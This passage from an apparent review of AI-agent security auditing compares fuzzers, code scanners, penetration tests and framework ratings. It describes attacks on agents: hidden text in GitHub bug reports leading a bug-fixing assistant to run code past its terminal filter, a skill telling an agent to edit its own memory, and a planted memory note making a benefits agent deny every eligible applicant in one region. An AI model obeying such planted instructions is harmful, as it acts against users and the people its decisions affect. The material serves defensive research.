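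Even when ToFu runs a tool, it may not test it properly. On a server for the content management system Sitecore, ToFu executed all 123 tools, but only one succeeded because the rest failed at login. Affected servers may also list more tools than average, and many unaffected tools may not accept the kind of input that needs the check. To measure unevenness, researchers would have to compare tools on the same server that need the same check and that ToFu could run properly.

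#### What ToFu missed

The three later runs produced 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. An owner who runs such a test once and finds nothing can't conclude that a tool is safe. Running the test for longer helps a little. ToFu found 231 of the 253 verified bugs within its usual minute per tool, and the other 22 only when the researchers ran 34 of the servers for much longer.

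ToFu also misses bugs when the language model selects the wrong checks. For one WordPress server that used JavaScript, the model selected a check that works only in Python. When the researchers turned on all 74 checks for every tool, they found 13 more real bugs, including five on that server. But the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

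ToFu tests one call at a time, so it would not find a chain like the one through the Git and Filesystem servers. The tests can also do harm. One server deleted files outside its workspace on the test machine, and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it. Ananto and colleagues recommend running such tests in a sandbox.

### Why six analyzers disagree

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analyzers on the same 273 servers. ToolFuzz has an agent use each tool and looks for errors and wrong answers. VIPER-MCP traces input through the code, then has an agent try to exploit what it finds. Cisco's MCP Scanner examines tool descriptions and whether the code matches them. CodeQL searches source code for known risky patterns, and the model Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each tool's code.

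The last column below shows how many servers ToFu and each analyzer would both flag if their results were unrelated. For CodeQL, that number is 118 × 95 / 273, or about 41.

| Analyzer | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | 118 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | 48 | 36 | 21 |
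| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |

ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers, but Sonnet did not flag 47 of the servers that ToFu did. The results from Cisco's scanner matched ToFu's hardly more often than chance would predict. Together, the six flagged 206 servers, or 75%, but this is not an estimate of how many have flaws, because many of the reports were unverified and ToolFuzz's own developers found that 46% of its reports of wrong answers were false.

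Much of the disagreement arises because the analyzers look for different things. Some of Cisco's rules flag a tool if its name or description mentions a powerful ability, such as sending email, even if the tool has a check. On a Google Workspace server, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu raised none. CodeQL's alerts were about issues such as sensitive values in logs, while ToFu could get only one tool to work because it had no Google account.

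For about 63% of the servers that another analyzer flagged and ToFu did not, ToFu never reached the relevant code because the server failed to start, stopped responding, or rejected every input. Programs that read code without running it avoid this problem. They can also find flaws that depend on timing, which testing one input at a time rarely reveals.

The analyzers also treat a tool's intended behavior differently. VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed exploits on 11 servers. ToFu reported nothing on four of these because the tools were supposed to run the code or commands they received. An owner might still want a sandbox around those tools, so a tool can work as documented and lack a safeguard it needs.

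Sometimes the analyzers got different results only because they tried different inputs. On a server for the database platform Directus, VIPER-MCP's code analysis found a suspicious path, but its agent tested the path with an ordinary public web address and did not confirm a bug. ToFu found the bug by trying hundreds of hostile values.

Automated testing is fairly quick. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports an average of about 15 minutes per server in a random sample of 500. At that rate, one machine would need about 230 days to test all 21,643 servers in the official registry, and 50 machines would need less than a week. Checking the results by hand would take far longer.

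### How often scanners are wrong

The largest test of scanners so far suggests that they raise far too many alarms. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different MCP servers, more than 37,000 of which can run. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners gave clearly inconsistent results.

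Because one server can have several alerts, more than half of the flagged servers can have flaws even if fewer than half of the alerts are correct. If each alert had a 50% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a server with three alerts would have an 87.5% chance of at least one real flaw. But a scanner that flags nearly every server does little to help an owner decide which to repair or remove.

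#### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a search of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories by the security company Trend Micro. An agent built on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and just over 15,000 remained after the researchers had the same model remove its mistakes. A second agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of those as exploitable, about 4% of the sample.

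Most of the 438 were wrong because the agent ignored the context. It sometimes warned that an attacker could change a database through a server that already let its users do so. Other flaws mattered only if the attacker could already reach a local server directly. But this category also included flaws that could let someone run code, and Oliveira and Fiser caution that some may still be exploitable.

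The paper estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, most likely about 770. The calculation mistakenly multiplies 4.1%, a share of reported vulnerabilities, by 19,000, a number of repositories. Applying the 4.1% to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of affected repositories would be lower, since the 93 confirmed cases appear to come from only 68 repositories.

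The true number could also be higher. Nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the second agent discarded. If that agent kept only 60% of the real vulnerabilities, the estimate of 610 would rise to about 1,020. Vulnerabilities that the first agent overlooked would raise it further.

Oliveira and Fiser chose not to count missing authentication because MCP servers so often lack it. This is defensible in a search for coding errors, but it leaves out the gap that Zhou and colleagues found on two in five live servers. As a measure of how well MCP servers are protected, the 4% figure is therefore too favorable. The second agent did not always follow the rule, and reported missing authentication in 17% of cases.

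#### A scan of OpenClaw

Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with Agent Audit, a program they developed to find security problems in agent code. It produced 680 findings and classified 615 (90.4%) as probably false. Of the remaining 65, it marked 31 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to review.

Most of the 615 findings concerned the broad access of OpenClaw's extensions. Nian and colleagues regard these as false alarms because OpenClaw's developers chose to trust plugins. An owner who needs tighter limits should still review these findings before discarding them.

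Of the 65 remaining findings, 58 were about exposed credentials and seven were about running code. One scanned skill contained an instruction for the agent to edit its own memory file, and another downloaded a script and ran it without verifying it.

Agent Audit also reported 617 findings in six other open-source agent projects. Of these findings, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 of the 617 were in the program's highest confidence category. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers should repeat their work with other tools.

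### Audits by people

#### Penetration tests of two proprietary agents

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission. IBM Research regularly tests internal and external systems, and Eykholt and colleagues describe two of its tests from 2025. Both tested products were proprietary, so outside researchers could not have scanned their code.

The first product was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner tagged a bug report, the assistant read it and looked for a fix. It had tools for browsing files and a terminal that accepted only certain commands. The terminal's filter checked the text of commands but did not account for permitted commands that can start other programs. Anyone who could file a bug report could therefore run code on the assistant's servers once an owner tagged the report.

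Sandboxing did not contain the damage, because the testers could connect from the assistant's container to an outside machine, and the container could reach storage with copies of other repositories. The developers treated the owner's tag as consent to anything the agent did. But GitHub's formatting can hide text from people reading the report while the agent still receives it, so owners could not know what they were approving.

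The second product let customers build their own agents. It ran their Python code with few restrictions because the developers expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work. One tool had a debugging page that ran code without the model, so protections that relied on the model's judgment did not apply. The container did not limit outgoing connections. It also kept data between sessions, which could expose one customer's files to another.

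Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to both teams. The researchers recommend sandboxes, limits on outgoing connections, access rules that depend on the task, and better logs, but do not describe the repairs.

A scan of the terminal tool might have found the weak filter, but it would not have revealed the storage behind it. The testers could follow an attack from one part of the system to the next. They also interviewed the developers and learned that the GitHub assistant's team had relied on its cloud service's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

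Two tests can't show how common such flaws are, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain how they chose the products. The tests also depended on good access. The testers had the GitHub assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, though they believe a determined outsider could have worked out much of this.

#### The Containment Gap

People can also compare frameworks against a fixed list of safeguards. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) assesses LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK against six principles, including checking each action against a policy before it runs, limiting which tools a session may use, and checking anything the agent writes to its long-term memory.

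Two raters scored each framework on each principle, using documentation, source code and published security studies. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a third rater helped settle their disagreements.

| Framework | On by default | Needs configuration | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0 | 5 | 1 |

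Coverage is 0 out of 18 if only safeguards that are on by default count, and 10 out of 18 (56%) if those a developer can turn on also count. The first figure is more useful for predicting how a hurried developer's agent will behave, and the second for judging what a careful developer can achieve.

The raters also marked as absent some safeguards that an agent may not need. The Agents SDK's only "absent" rating was for checking what the agent writes to memory. The raters gave that rating because the SDK has no memory of its own, but an agent without long-term memory does not need the check.

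The ratings do not measure how well a safeguard works, so Hossain and colleagues also tested a LangChain agent that decided claims for welfare benefits. In all 100 attempts to misuse its tools, the agent read files outside its folder, contacted forbidden services or changed protected files. They then added a gate that allowed only listed tools and folders, and it blocked all 100 attempts. This shows that the missing check matters, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the gate, so a real attacker might still get past it.

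In another test, researchers planted one false note in the agent's memory telling it to deny low-income applicants from one region. The agent then wrongly denied every eligible applicant there. When they repeated the attack with more complicated eligibility rules, wrongful denials in the targeted group rose 3.5-fold while overall accuracy held steady. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed the attack.

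### What a benchmark with known gaps would settle

The methods miss different things, partly because they examine an agent at different times. Nian and colleagues point out that a review before deployment can't establish what the agent will do, and that a review afterward can draw only on the details someone recorded.

| Method | Gaps it can find | Gaps it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of documentation and settings | Safeguards that are absent or off by default | Safeguards that are on but don't work |
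| Scan of source code or descriptions | Known risky patterns, even in tools that won't run | Flaws that depend on purpose or context |
| Fuzzing | Bad inputs that a tool accepts | Tools behind a login and chains of several calls |
| Scan from the internet | Public servers without a login | Local tools and safeguards inside the framework |
| Penetration test | Routes that cross several tools or systems | Routes the testers have no time to try |
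| Harmless test by the owner | A limit that fails in the owner's own setup | Any limit the owner doesn't think to test |

Scans from the internet also miss many of the servers they are meant to cover. Padilla confirmed about 640 active servers, while the search service Censys estimated in May 2026 that there were over 21,000 MCP-related addresses.

Nobody has a complete list of the gaps in a real agent, so it is hard to measure how much any of these methods misses. Researchers can get around this by building the flaws themselves. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 deliberately malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of them. Its developers may have improved it since, but the result shows that scanners can miss most of what they should find, as well as raise false alarms.

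A benchmark for uneven safeguards would need a different design. Its agents should have tools with forgotten checks, helpers that the model can call by mistake, and repairs that cover only one path. They should also have harmless differences, such as a timetable tool without a login, so that researchers can count false alarms. All the tools should have working accounts and data, or the benchmark will penalize methods that run the tools. Some agents should stay secret so that developers can't adjust their scanners to fit them.

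Researchers would also have to choose a realistic number of gaps. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of missing safeguards and wrongly flags 10% of working ones. If 500 of 1,000 required safeguards are missing, the scanner produces 450 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alerts are correct. If only 50 are missing, it produces 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct. The low accuracy that Chen and colleagues found could reflect bad scanners, rare flaws or both.

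Such a benchmark would show which methods find which kinds of gap, how many false alarms each causes, and whether combining two is worth the extra work. It could not show how common gaps are in real agents, because its designers would decide how many to include. They would also have to decide which safeguards each tool needs, and owners with different risks could reasonably disagree.
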